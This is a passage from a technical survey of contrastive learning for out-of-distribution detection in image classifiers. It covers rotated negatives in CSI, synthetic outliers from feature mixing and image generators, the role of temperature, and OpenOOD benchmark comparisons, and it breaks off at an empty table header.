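A loss that pushes outliers away requires outliers, and suitable ones can be hard to find, so many methods make synthetic outliers from the ID data. The simplest way is to alter an ID image, for example by rotating it. SimCLR also alters images, but it uses the altered copies as positives, which trains the network to ignore the alteration. Using them as negatives instead trains the network to treat the alteration as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

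### What positives teach a network to ignore

SimCLR changes the colours of most copies at random and turns some grey. One copy of a brown dog may come out bluish and the other grey, and the loss pulls their representations together. The network learns to ignore coat colour, so a fox's rust-coloured coat no longer helps distinguish it from a dog.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, point out that such networks can perform poorly when a task depends on colour, such as telling red cars from yellow ones. *Feature Dropout* (2022) gives identifying bird species as another example. According to *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022), ignoring colour improves performance on most ImageNet categories but reduces it on flowers, while ignoring rotation does the opposite.

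Xiao and colleagues put several heads on a shared encoder. Each head is invariant to every augmentation except one, so one stays sensitive to colour and another to rotation. They tested this design on classification, not on OOD detection.

Leaving out the colour changes makes detection worse on ordinary photographs. Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested it with the other nine as outliers. The average AUROC was 87.9%, but it fell to 78.8% without the colour changes and 78.4% without the grey copies. It probably fell because two crops of one photograph share their colours, so the network can match them without learning much about shapes. With the grey copies as negatives instead of positives, AUROC was 88.3%.

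Adding rotated copies of images as positives lowered AUROC to 76.5%. To give an upside-down car and an upright one similar embeddings, the network has to ignore whether the wheels are above or below the roof. The outliers in this test were upright photographs of other classes, so the drop reflects a loss of information about shape. A road camera using this detector would probably also fail to detect that a car had overturned.

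### A CSI training step

CSI, the method of Tack and colleagues, uses rotated copies as negatives. A training step goes as follows:

1. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees turn 128 photographs into 512 images.
2. Random crops, mirroring and colour changes make two copies of each image, so the batch holds 1,024 pictures.
3. The SimCLR loss treats the 512 images as unrelated. An anchor's positive is its other copy at the same rotation. The remaining 1,022 pictures are negatives, including six that show the same photograph at a different angle.
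4. A linear layer on top of the encoder predicts which of the four rotations each picture has undergone, and a cross-entropy loss penalises its mistakes.
5. The optimiser lowers the sum of the two losses.

Suppose an image of an upright dog has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its other upright copy, 0.7 to an upside-down copy and 0.2 to an image of a different dog. With CSI's temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are 4.95, 4.06 and 1.49. The upside-down copy accounts for 39% of their sum and the different dog for 14%, so the upside-down copy pushes the upright image away almost three times as hard.

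Both copies of the dog have the same fur and colour, so the network can separate them only by features such as the position of the head and legs. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) states the general rule that negatives should keep most low-level features of the ID data but change the high-level meaning. To predict the rotation, the network must also learn which way up a dog normally stands.

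Without contrasting rotated copies or predicting the rotation, AUROC on single CIFAR-10 classes was 87.9%. Predicting the rotation instead of contrasting images gave 88.6%, contrasting the rotated copies gave 91.6%, and doing both gave 94.3%. Tack and colleagues changed the detection score to match each training loss, so these gains combine better training with better scoring. The full score uses all four rotations of the test image and 40 random copies of each, so the network runs 160 times per image.

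### Choosing an alteration

To find good negatives, Tack and colleagues measure the "OOD-ness" of each alteration. They train plain SimCLR on the ID images and calculate its AUROC with the original images as ID and the altered ones as OOD. This test needs no real outliers. They also want the altered images to remain meaningful, because replacing every photograph with random dots would score highly but teach the network little about what the photographs show.

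They compared six alterations on single CIFAR-10 classes. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image, shuffling rearranges equal parts of it, and the Sobel filter leaves mainly the edges. The last two columns give the AUROC (%) for real outliers when training used the alteration for positives or for negatives:

| Alteration | OOD-ness | As positive | As negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
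| Shuffling | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

All six alterations worked better as negatives than as positives, and as negatives they all beat plain SimCLR's 87.9%. The two with the highest OOD-ness helped most. Among the other four, OOD-ness predicted the benefit poorly, since noise helped more than cutout despite its lower OOD-ness. Combining alterations added little, and the best combination, rotation with blur, reached 94.7%.

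### How much CSI improves detection

Tack and colleagues compared CSI with earlier methods on three datasets, using one class as ID and the others as outliers (AUROC, %):

| Dataset | Best earlier method | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet-30 | 85.7 | 91.6 |

The best earlier methods also trained a network to recognise rotations and other transformations. Plain SimCLR scored 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and did not beat them, so the improvement comes from combining the two approaches.

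CSI's errors depend on which class is ID. It detected dogs with an AUROC of only 67.0% when trained on cats, but detected cats with 90.3% when trained on dogs. Similarly, a network trained on trucks reached 72.3% on cars, while one trained on cars reached 95.0% on trucks. This may be because the cat and truck photographs are more varied, which makes similar classes harder to distinguish from them.

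Rotated negatives did not make the features better for classification. A linear classifier reached 90.5% accuracy with features from SimCLR and 90.2% with features from CSI, both trained without labels on all of CIFAR-10.

The version with labels replaces SimCLR with SupCon and gives each combination of class and rotation its own label. Ten classes become 40, and upside-down dogs form a separate cluster from upright ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID and the highest class probability as the score, the results (%) were:

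| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0 | 88.6 | 85.8 |
| SupCon | 93.8 | 97.3 | 88.6 |
| CSI with labels | 94.8 | 96.5 | 90.5 |
| CSI with labels, averaged over rotations | 96.1 | 97.9 | 92.2 |

Here the rotations improved accuracy as well. They helped detect the near outliers from CIFAR-100, although part of that gain comes from averaging four predictions for each test image.

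### Images with no natural upright

Rotated negatives fail on images with no natural upright orientation, as Le-Gia and Ahn found with blood cells and aerial photographs. A rotated photograph of cloth still looks like an ordinary one, so the loss pushes apart images that belong together. When Tack and colleagues used one set of texture images as ID and another as OOD, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with noise did better. They mention steel surfaces as another example.

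Rotated photographs of some everyday objects also still resemble normal ones. *Attention Map-guided Two-stage Anomaly Detection using Hard Augmentation* (2021) notes that this happens with birds and airplanes because they fly in varying directions. Airplanes were the hardest CIFAR-10 class for a network that Tack and colleagues trained only to recognise rotations, with an AUROC of 78.3%.

Knowledge of the objects can determine which augmentations to use. For MVTec-AD, a dataset of industrial products for defect detection, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) adds rotated copies to the normal examples only for hazelnuts and screws, which already appear at all angles in the training images. The other 13 categories have a standard orientation.

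Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, treat a rotated copy of an image as a positive if it is close in meaning to the original, and as a negative otherwise. They decide this separately for each image, without labels. This method improved contrastive learning in their experiments.

Even when images have a clear upright orientation, training with only one kind of negative can teach the network a shortcut. *Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure* (2024) warns that the network may learn to equate "rotated" with "anomalous". An upright outlier, such as a fox, would then look normal. CSI's results on upright outliers show that its networks learn more than this shortcut, but the shortcut could still weaken detection.

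### Compact features without rotated negatives

Rotated copies may help for a reason other than their resemblance to outliers. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) obtained its best CIFAR-10 result, an AUROC of 93.7%, by treating both rotated and mirrored copies as separate images, even though a mirrored dog looks like any other dog.

This may be because SimCLR tends to space all its training images evenly. If they all show upright dogs, their representations spread over the whole hypersphere and leave no empty region for outliers. Adding altered copies confines the representations of upright dogs to part of the hypersphere.

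Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2023), in *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, found evidence that embeddings spread out during training. They trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for thousands of epochs. Detection was best after a few hundred epochs and then got much worse, while the concentration κ of a von Mises-Fisher distribution fitted to the embeddings fell steadily. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the features hardly changed over the same period, so the features had kept their information but were arranged in a way that was less suitable for detection.

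Their solution is to scale the encoder's output to length 1 before it enters the projection head. The network can then lower its loss only by changing the output's direction. With this change, the embeddings stayed more concentrated and detection performance declined much less during long training.

Yousef and colleagues also tested the change on SimSiam, a method that pulls together two copies of an image and uses no negatives at all. In some tests, they polluted the training set by making 10% of it outliers, as might happen when nobody has checked the data. The AUROC (%) for single classes was:

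| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, polluted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.3 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| SimCLR, normalised | 88.9 | 79.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| SimCLR with altered negatives | 90.7 | 79.6 | 84.7 | 80.5 |
| SimCLR, normalised, with altered negatives | 92.9 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 82.8 |
| SimSiam, normalised | 91.7 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Normalisation helped SimCLR most on the polluted CIFAR-10 data, where it added 14 points. Altered negatives improved normalised SimCLR by a further 3 to 4 points on each test, so the two techniques complement each other. Altered negatives gave the paper's best results in three of these four columns.

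The best detectors without rotated negatives come close to CSI on clean data and beat it on polluted data. Yousef and colleagues combined scores from several layers of normalised SimSiam and reached an AUROC of 92.5% on clean CIFAR-10, where CSI reached 94.3%, and 88.5% on polluted CIFAR-10, where CSI reached 84.5%. Their detector runs the network only once per test image but trains for 4,000 epochs, compared with CSI's 1,000.

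### Mixing features from two classes

Making an outlier by altering an image requires guessing what will make it look unfamiliar. OPSupCon, the method of Seifi and colleagues, can avoid this guesswork by making synthetic outliers directly from embeddings. Like Ming and colleagues, they expect many outliers to fall between known classes.

OPSupCon takes the encoder output fᵢ of an ID image, finds the most similar output fⱼ from a different class, and mixes them:

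f = λfᵢ + (1 − λ)fⱼ

Choosing the most similar output puts the mix in the narrow gap between two classes, where an outlier is hard to detect. The method draws a new λ each time from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3.

Suppose that a dog has the embedding (0.96, 0.28) and that the most similar image from another class is a cat at (0.28, 0.96). Their cosine is 0.54, an angle of 57 degrees. With λ = 0.6, the mix is

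0.6 × (0.96, 0.28) + 0.4 × (0.28, 0.96) = (0.688, 0.552).

The mix has a cosine of 0.92 to the dog and 0.82 to the cat, so it lies about 22 degrees from the dog and 35 from the cat. It then passes through the projection head, where L_head pushes it away from the ID images. This loss has half the weight it has with real outliers, and OPSupCon leaves out L_enc.

Some mixes are unconvincing outliers. About one draw in seven puts λ within 0.1 of 0 or 1. In the example, such a mix would lie within about 5 degrees of the genuine dog or cat, and the loss would push it away from an image it closely resembles.

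The average FPR95 (%) over ten OOD datasets was:

| Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 55.4 |
| Mixed features | 13.5 | 51.3 |
| Real images from Textures | 12.0 | 51.0 |

On CIFAR-100, mixing worked nearly as well as real outliers. Its benefit on CIFAR-10 came entirely from Places365, where FPR95 fell from 27.0% to 14.5%. Averaged over the other nine datasets, FPR95 was 13.1% without outliers and 13.4% with mixed features. The Places365 result also depends on the score. On the same network, FPR95 was 22.8% with the highest class probability and 27.2% with the energy score.

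With CIFAR-100 as ID, mixing did not help detect near outliers from CIFAR-10, and FPR95 went from 83.5% to 84.1%. This is surprising because near outliers should be the most likely to fall between known classes.

A larger network left more errors for mixing to reduce. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 71.2% without outliers, 53.4% with mixed features and 45.2% with real outliers from Textures. Combining mixed and real outliers can lower FPR95 further. In shorter training runs on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 22.3% with mixed features, 19.5% with Textures and 18.5% with both.

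Seifi and colleagues found that training with mixed features for a few epochs is enough, and that training for many epochs can make detection worse. They observed that the ID clusters tighten during training, while the mixes, which are made from the same changing embeddings, become harder to distinguish from ID images.

### Sampling features around a class

Other methods sample new embeddings from a model of each class. VOS, an earlier method that Seifi and colleagues include in their comparisons, assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and uses that distribution to sample outliers. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies a general technique for sampling from complicated distributions.

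*VMF-GOS* (2026) works on the hypersphere and is designed for long-tailed data without auxiliary outliers. It models each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution and samples outliers from a ring around the class where ID images are rare. To locate the ring, it uses the fact that, for a tightly concentrated class with prototype μ, the quantity

2κ(1 − μ · z)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose percentiles are easy to calculate. For example, with 128 entries and κ = 500, a typical image lies about 29 degrees from the prototype, and only 5% of images lie more than about 32 degrees away. A ring just beyond 32 degrees would therefore contain few ID images but would still be very close to the class.

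### Outliers from image generators

A generative model can produce whole images that resemble the known classes. *FodFoM*, by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), does this with several pretrained models:

1. BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, describes each ID image, and the method adds the class name to the caption.
2. The text encoder of CLIP turns the caption into an embedding t.
3. For each class, the method selects the captions least similar to the class average μ (30% of them for the CIFAR datasets).
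4. It moves each selected embedding slightly further from the average.
5. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns the new embedding into a picture.

The fourth step uses

t′ = t + γ(t − μ)/‖t − μ‖

where γ is the size of the step. For CIFAR, the largest γ is 0.00015. If t has length 1, this turns it by less than a hundredth of a degree. The differences between the generated pictures and ordinary ID images therefore probably come mostly from the unusual captions and the generator itself, and some pictures of "outlier" dogs may simply show dogs.

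The method also makes outliers from backgrounds. In a photograph of a dog, for example, GroundingDINO, a model that locates objects from a text description, finds the dog, and a filter blurs that region. The remaining lawn or sofa becomes an outlier, which discourages the network from recognising dogs by their surroundings. The method skips photographs in which the object fills more than half the image.

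The synthetic outliers all share one extra label, so with ten ID classes, the classifier learns eleven. Both the cross-entropy and SupCon losses use this label. The detection score, a version of the energy score, uses only the outputs for the ten ID classes.

With a ResNet-18 and six far-OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 8.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.6% for CIDER, the best of the other methods. On CIFAR-100, it was 33.2%, compared with 52.5% for NPOS, which samples outliers in feature space. An ablation separates the effects of the contrastive loss and the two kinds of picture (average FPR95, %):

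| Training | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| With SupCon | 58.1 | 40.5 |
| With background pictures | 53.3 | 35.5 |
| With generated pictures | 40.9 | 36.3 |
| With both kinds of picture | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| With both kinds of picture and SupCon | 33.2 | 33.4 |

The pictures account for most of the improvement. Once training includes both kinds, SupCon lowers FPR95 by only about 2 points on either dataset.

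The CIFAR-100 gains are uneven. Compared with CIDER, FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 28.2% on resized LSUN and from 82.8% to 42.3% on Places365, but it hardly changed on Textures and rose slightly on SVHN. The generated pictures and the LSUN scenes were both shrunk to 32×32 pixels, so the network may have partly learned to recognise traces of the resizing. The advantage also nearly disappeared with a ResNet-34, where FPR95 was 44.6%, compared with 45.8% for NPOS.

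Chen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID and tested on NINCO, a set of difficult outliers checked for accidental ID objects. They report an AUROC of 87.3%, compared with 86.0% for SSD+, a much smaller advantage than on the far outliers for CIFAR-100.

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, which learns an embedding space that links ID images to their class names, then samples unlikely points in that space and turns them into images with a diffusion model. Chen and colleagues object that the method requires additional training and has trouble with class names of more than one word. *GOOD* (2025) instead guides the sampling of a diffusion model without training it further.

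### Whether to group synthetic outliers

The synthetic outliers of Chen and colleagues share a label, so SupCon pulls the embedding of an outlier ship towards that of an outlier dog. The network might do this by relying on traces of how the images were made. Their networks must have learned more than this, because they also detect many real outlier photographs. But the ablation does not show whether grouping the synthetic outliers helps, because the version without SupCon still uses the shared label in its cross-entropy loss.

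OPSupCon avoids the issue by ignoring similarities between outliers. CSI with labels groups outliers more narrowly, so an upside-down dog belongs with other upside-down dogs but not with upside-down cats.

CSI without labels pushes all the rotated photographs apart, as does FIRM, the method of Lunardi and colleagues, to stop varied synthetic outliers from collapsing together. But when Tack and colleagues added real outliers to CSI in the same way, detection got worse, which they attribute to the unnecessary work of telling the outliers apart. The source of the outliers may explain the difference, because a network still learns about dogs when it tells apart two rotated training photographs of them, but not when it tells apart real outliers such as a teapot and a bridge.

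## Temperature

SimCLR, SupCon, CIDER and OPSupCon all divide cosine similarities by a temperature τ before taking exponentials. With a low τ, the loss pushes the anchor mainly away from the few negatives most similar to it, while a high τ makes it push away from all negatives almost equally. Researchers have reached different conclusions about which is better for detecting outliers.

### The push on one negative

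The SimCLR loss for one anchor is

ℓ = −sₚ/τ + log Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ)

The cosine sₙ of a particular negative appears in only one term of the sum, exp(sₙ/τ), whose derivative is exp(sₙ/τ)/τ. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its contents divided by the contents, so

∂ℓ/∂sₙ = (1/τ) · exp(sₙ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ) = qₙ/τ

where qₙ is the negative's share of the sum. The derivative is positive, so lowering the cosine lowers the loss, and training pushes the negative away with strength qₙ/τ. For two negatives of the same anchor, the sum cancels and the ratio of the pushes is exp((s₁ − s₂)/τ).

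Suppose that the anchor is a dog, its positive has a cosine of 0.9, and two negatives have cosines of 0.7 and 0.1. The pushes are:

| τ | Negative at 0.7 | Negative at 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000002 | Almost 0 | About 10²⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.003 | 403 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.8 |

At τ = 0.1, the loss pushes almost only the first negative away from the anchor. At τ = 1, it pushes the first negative less than twice as hard as the second. At τ = 0.01, it hardly pushes either, because the positive's similarity to the anchor already exceeds the first negative's by 0.2, which is 20 times τ.

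### What low and high temperatures do to clusters

As τ approaches zero, τℓ approaches

max(0, maxₙ sₙ − sₚ)

which is a triplet loss with no margin, applied to the hardest negative. Any small gap between the positive and the negatives satisfies it. Winkens and colleagues pretrain with batches of 2,048 images, so each anchor has 4,094 negatives. If all of these are equally similar to the anchor, the positive reaches a share of one half when its cosine exceeds theirs by τ log 4,094, or 8.3τ. The required gap is 0.083 at τ = 0.01 and 0.83 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1 it would be 8.3, but two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the loss never stops pushing.

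At a very high temperature τ, the loss depends on the negatives only through their average cosine. Over all pairs of images, this average is as low as possible whenever the embeddings sum to zero. Embeddings spread evenly over the hypersphere sum to zero, but so do embeddings with cats at one pole and dogs at the opposite pole. A high τ therefore allows clusters. A low τ tends to break them up if the loss treats images of the same class as negatives, because it pushes the closest negatives apart hardest. At τ = 1, SimCLR still favours an even spread, but less strongly than at τ = 0.1.

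In prototype losses such as CIDER's, τ is also the inverse of the concentration κ of a von Mises-Fisher distribution (κ = 1/τ), so a low temperature describes tightly concentrated classes. At an angle θ from the prototype, the density is exp(−κ(1 − cos θ)) times its peak. At 30 degrees, this factor is 0.87 for τ = 1, 0.26 for τ = 0.1 and about 0.0000015 for τ = 0.01.

Training with a low temperature does not necessarily produce tight clusters. Suppose there are 100 classes and an image's embedding is at right angles to every prototype except its own. To give the correct class a probability of at least 99%, its cosine with its own prototype must be at least τ log(99 × 99), or 9.19τ. At τ = 0.1, the embedding must lie within 23 degrees of the prototype, but at τ = 0.05 it can be 63 degrees away. The lower temperature allows looser clusters because images can be farther from their prototypes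 and still have a low loss.

### SimCLR with cross-entropy

Winkens and colleagues tried five temperatures in their combination of SimCLR and cross-entropy. The AUROC (%) was as follows, with the ID dataset first:

| τ | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Places365 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.8 | 52.2 | 62.5 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 54.1 |
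| 0.1 | 77.4 | 94.4 | 84.5 | 91.8 | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 99.5 | 94.9 |
| 1 | 78.7 | 95.7 | 86.6 | 92.9 | 99.5 | 94.7 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 96.4 | 84.6 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 93.4 |

At τ = 0.01, detection was close to chance on most pairs, likely because the loss stops providing a training signal once each positive is slightly more similar to the anchor than the negatives are.

Winkens and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures consistently help and that τ = 1 is best. The evidence for this is weak for temperatures of 0.1 and above. The best value is 1 on the first pair and 0.5 on three others, and these values tie on the remaining two pairs. Averaged over all six pairs, AUROC is 90.4% at τ = 0.1, 91.3% at 0.5, 91.4% at 1 and 90.7% at 2.

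Even the 1.3-point gain on the first pair, from τ = 0.1 to τ = 1, is not much larger than the variation between experiments. Different tables in the paper report 78.3%, 78.6% and 78.7% for what appears to be the same setting. The results clearly rule out τ = 0.01 for this method, but they give little reason to prefer 1 to 0.5.

### CIDER

Ming and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with CIDER. They varied τ with CIFAR-100 as ID, averaged the results over their five far-OOD datasets, and found that a relatively small temperature worked better. They note that low temperatures also suit classification, because hard negatives then receive larger gradients and the classes become easier to separate.

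Their default temperature of 0.1 comes from SSD+, as do the learning rate and batch size. Winkens and colleagues recommend a value ten times higher, but their method also worked reasonably well at 0.1, so the two papers disagree mainly about whether to use a higher temperature.

### Why the two results might differ

Neither paper tests the reasons for this disagreement, so the explanations here are inferences from the losses and the published results.

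SimCLR's negatives include other images of the anchor's class. In a batch of 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, about 408 of the 4,094 negatives for a cat image are also cats. If these have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the anchor and all other negatives have a cosine similarity of 0, the other cats account for 98% of the total repulsion at τ = 0.1, so the loss mostly pushes images of the same class apart. At τ = 1, they account for 17%. CIDER compares each image with class prototypes, so its negatives always come from other classes and a low temperature does not cause this problem.

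Winkens and colleagues found that raising τ from 0.1 to 1 increased AUROC by 1.3 to 2.1 points with CIFAR-100 as ID, but by at most 1.1 points with CIFAR-10. If class splitting were the main problem, the gain should be larger on CIFAR-10, where a batch contains ten times as many negatives from the anchor's class. CIFAR-10 left less room for improvement, so the results don't disprove this explanation, but they don't support it either. The cross-entropy loss also pulls each class back together, which may limit the harm from splitting.

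Changing τ also changes the balance between the two losses, because the forces in SimCLR contain a factor of 1/τ and those in cross-entropy do not. Raising τ from 0.1 to 1 can therefore act like giving cross-entropy up to ten times as much weight. When Winkens and colleagues raised that weight from 10 to 100, AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 77.9% to 78.6%. This change of balance could account for part of the apparent benefit of a high temperature.

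CIDER's dispersion loss also uses τ, which gives a separate reason for a low temperature. Suppose the leopard prototype has a cosine of 0.9 with the tiger prototype and 0 with the other 98. At τ = 0.1, the tiger accounts for 98.8% of the leopard's sum, so the loss works almost entirely on separating these two classes. At τ = 1, the tiger's share is only 2.4%, and the loss has little effect on the pair that most needs separating. With a hundred classes, many of them similar, this seems the most plausible reason that a low temperature suits CIDER.

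The choice of outliers alone cannot explain the disagreement. Both papers test CIFAR-100 against SVHN and Places365, and Winkens and colleagues found that τ = 0.1 performed worst of the four higher temperatures on both pairs.

The detection scores also differ, since Winkens and colleagues use class Gaussians and Ming and colleagues use nearest neighbours. Wu and Goodman (2020) argue in *A Simple Framework for Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* that label-free contrastive losses push embeddings to spread evenly, and that density estimates become less useful the more evenly the embeddings are spread. A low τ could therefore weaken the Gaussian score. But the distance to the k-th neighbour also measures density, so it should have the same weakness. CIDER avoids the problem mainly because its training gathers each class around a prototype.

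Evenly spread embeddings may still contain the information needed for detection. Wu and Goodman trained a second network to predict an uncertainty for each SimCLR embedding, with a separate variance for each dimension. Without class labels, this method reached an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 94.5% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. With a single variance for all dimensions, it reached 83.5% and 53.6%, so the form of the score can matter far more than a moderate change of temperature.

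Differences in the network and its training may also matter more than temperature. Ming and colleagues ran SimCLR with cross-entropy on a ResNet-18 for 500 epochs and got an AUROC of 86.7% for CIFAR-10 against Places365. Winkens and colleagues used a much wider ResNet-50, trained it for longer, and got at least 93.4% at every temperature from 0.1 to 2. A convincing test would vary τ for both losses while keeping the network, training time and score the same.

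### Temperatures in other methods

Other methods also use values between 0.1 and 1. CSI uses 0.5, and Zhou and colleagues use 0.3 in their SupCon experiments on text. These values are not directly comparable, because the right temperature depends on what the loss compares and how many negatives it uses.

APEX, an adaptive-prototype method by Peng and colleagues, uses separate temperatures for comparing images with prototypes, comparing prototypes with one another, and combining prototype quality into a detection score. Varying the first two independently could show whether CIDER's preference for a low τ comes from the compactness loss or the dispersion loss, but the APEX ablations instead vary the number of prototypes and the strength of the score adjustment.

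Seifi and colleagues use τ in both of OPSupCon's outlier terms but report neither its value nor an ablation. The effect of τ on L_head, the term that pushes outliers away from ID images, can be derived from the gradient. In the earlier example of a dog and a cat pushing an outlier away, raising τ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the total push from 10 to 1 and the dog's share of it from 99.3% to 62%.

Lowering the temperature τ therefore pushes an outlier harder, and more directly away from the most similar ID image. L_proto, which pulls ID images towards their prototypes, does not contain τ, so its influence relative to L_head falls as τ falls. An ablation of τ in OPSupCon would have to adjust the weights of the loss terms to separate these effects.

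### Changing the temperature during training

A network can also learn its own temperature. Differentiating the SimCLR loss with respect to τ gives

∂ℓ/∂τ = (sₚ − Σₐ qₐsₐ)/τ²

The sum is the average of all the cosines, including the positive's, weighted by their shares. If the positive is the most similar image, the derivative is positive and lowering τ reduces the loss. A temperature shared by all images will therefore tend to fall as training succeeds, unless something stops it.

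For a difficult image, raising τ can reduce the loss. With a positive at cosine 0.3, a negative at 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the weighted average of the cosines is 0.49. This is higher than the positive's 0.3, so the derivative of the loss with respect to τ is negative.

*Temperature as Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* (2021) uses this effect for detection. The network predicts a temperature for each image, and a high temperature indicates that the image is difficult and may be an outlier. On benchmark images, this method detected outliers better than other ways of estimating uncertainty, such as combining several networks.

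*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* instead lowers the temperature during training, by different amounts for different classes. In a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, the largest class's temperature falls from 0.1 to 0.01 over 200 epochs, and smaller classes' temperatures fall less. The stated aim is to push outliers and the large classes apart more strongly and to pull each small class together. A temperature of 0.01 failed for Winkens and colleagues, but here the network reaches it only after training at higher temperatures, and with a different loss.

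*Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning* (2025) recommends the opposite schedule for open-set recognition, a closely related task in which a classifier must reject new classes. Starting with a low temperature and raising it worked better than keeping it fixed or lowering it. The rising schedule produced tighter clusters for the known classes and left the unknown ones further away, and the benefit grew with the number of classes. The prototype calculation also predicts tighter clusters, since a higher τ requires a larger gap between the correct class and the others.

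These two studies differ in their losses and in how evenly their images are divided among the classes, so neither schedule is a safe general rule. Schedules also add settings to tune, such as the highest and lowest temperatures. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes this objection and replaces the division by τ.

### Temperature scaling in a trained classifier

Some detectors use a different temperature, T, which divides a classifier's class scores before they become probabilities. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) distinguishes several uses of temperature, including learning better embeddings, softening predictions and calibrating confidence. The τ in a contrastive loss serves the first purpose, and changing it requires retraining. T can be changed in a trained classifier without affecting the embeddings.

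*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which raises T and makes a small change to the input image. Suppose that a classifier with three classes gives a dog the scores 10, 6 and 0, and a fox the scores 8, 2 and 1. The highest class probabilities are:

| T | Dog (ID) | Fox (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.491 | 0.489 |
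| 100 | 0.3490 | 0.3479 |

At T = 1, the fox looks more familiar because its top score is further ahead of the second. At high T, the probability depends mainly on the average gap between the top score and the rest, which is 7 for the dog and 6.5 for the fox. Raising T further barely changes the ranking. The ODIN paper finds the same pattern in real classifiers, where large values of T improve detection but the benefit levels off.

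In the comparison by Ming and colleagues, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 57.7% with the ordinary highest class probability and 38.4% with ODIN. On CIFAR-100, the drop was smaller, from 83.1% to 78.7%. Part of each drop may come from ODIN's change to the image rather than from its temperature.

Rescaling would not help a detector that uses the largest cosine to a prototype or the cosine to the k-th neighbour, because dividing every cosine by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

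A temperature on class scores can also be part of training. *AOE* (2026) adds one to outlier exposure, where the usual targets for outliers can be too uniform and harm classification of the known classes. The method worked best when the network learned the temperature together with its features.

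## What the benchmarks show

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of each method, who chose their own outliers, network and length of training. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD, runs many detectors on the same tests. Contrastive methods look weaker on OpenOOD than in the papers that introduced them, especially on near outliers.

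### How OpenOOD tests a detector

The first version, *OpenOOD*, supported 35 methods, with one training run for each. Version 1.5 supports 40 and averages three runs, except on the full ImageNet. It has four standard tests:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
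| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K (the full set) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the known classes. They also excluded the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, whose visible artefacts make detection trivial. Several papers on contrastive methods include resized LSUN in their averages.

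Researchers can tune a detector's adjustable settings on validation outliers, whose classes do not appear in the test. For CIFAR, these outliers come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet. The remaining classes form half of the near-OOD test, so tuning still uses some information about the kind of image in the test.

### Contrastive methods against ordinary classifiers

Many of the competitors are post-hoc scores, which use a classifier that has already been trained with cross-entropy. The table compares CIDER with three of them. RMDS is a variant of Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC (%) reported by Zhang and colleagues was:

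| Test | Highest class probability | Energy | RMDS | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
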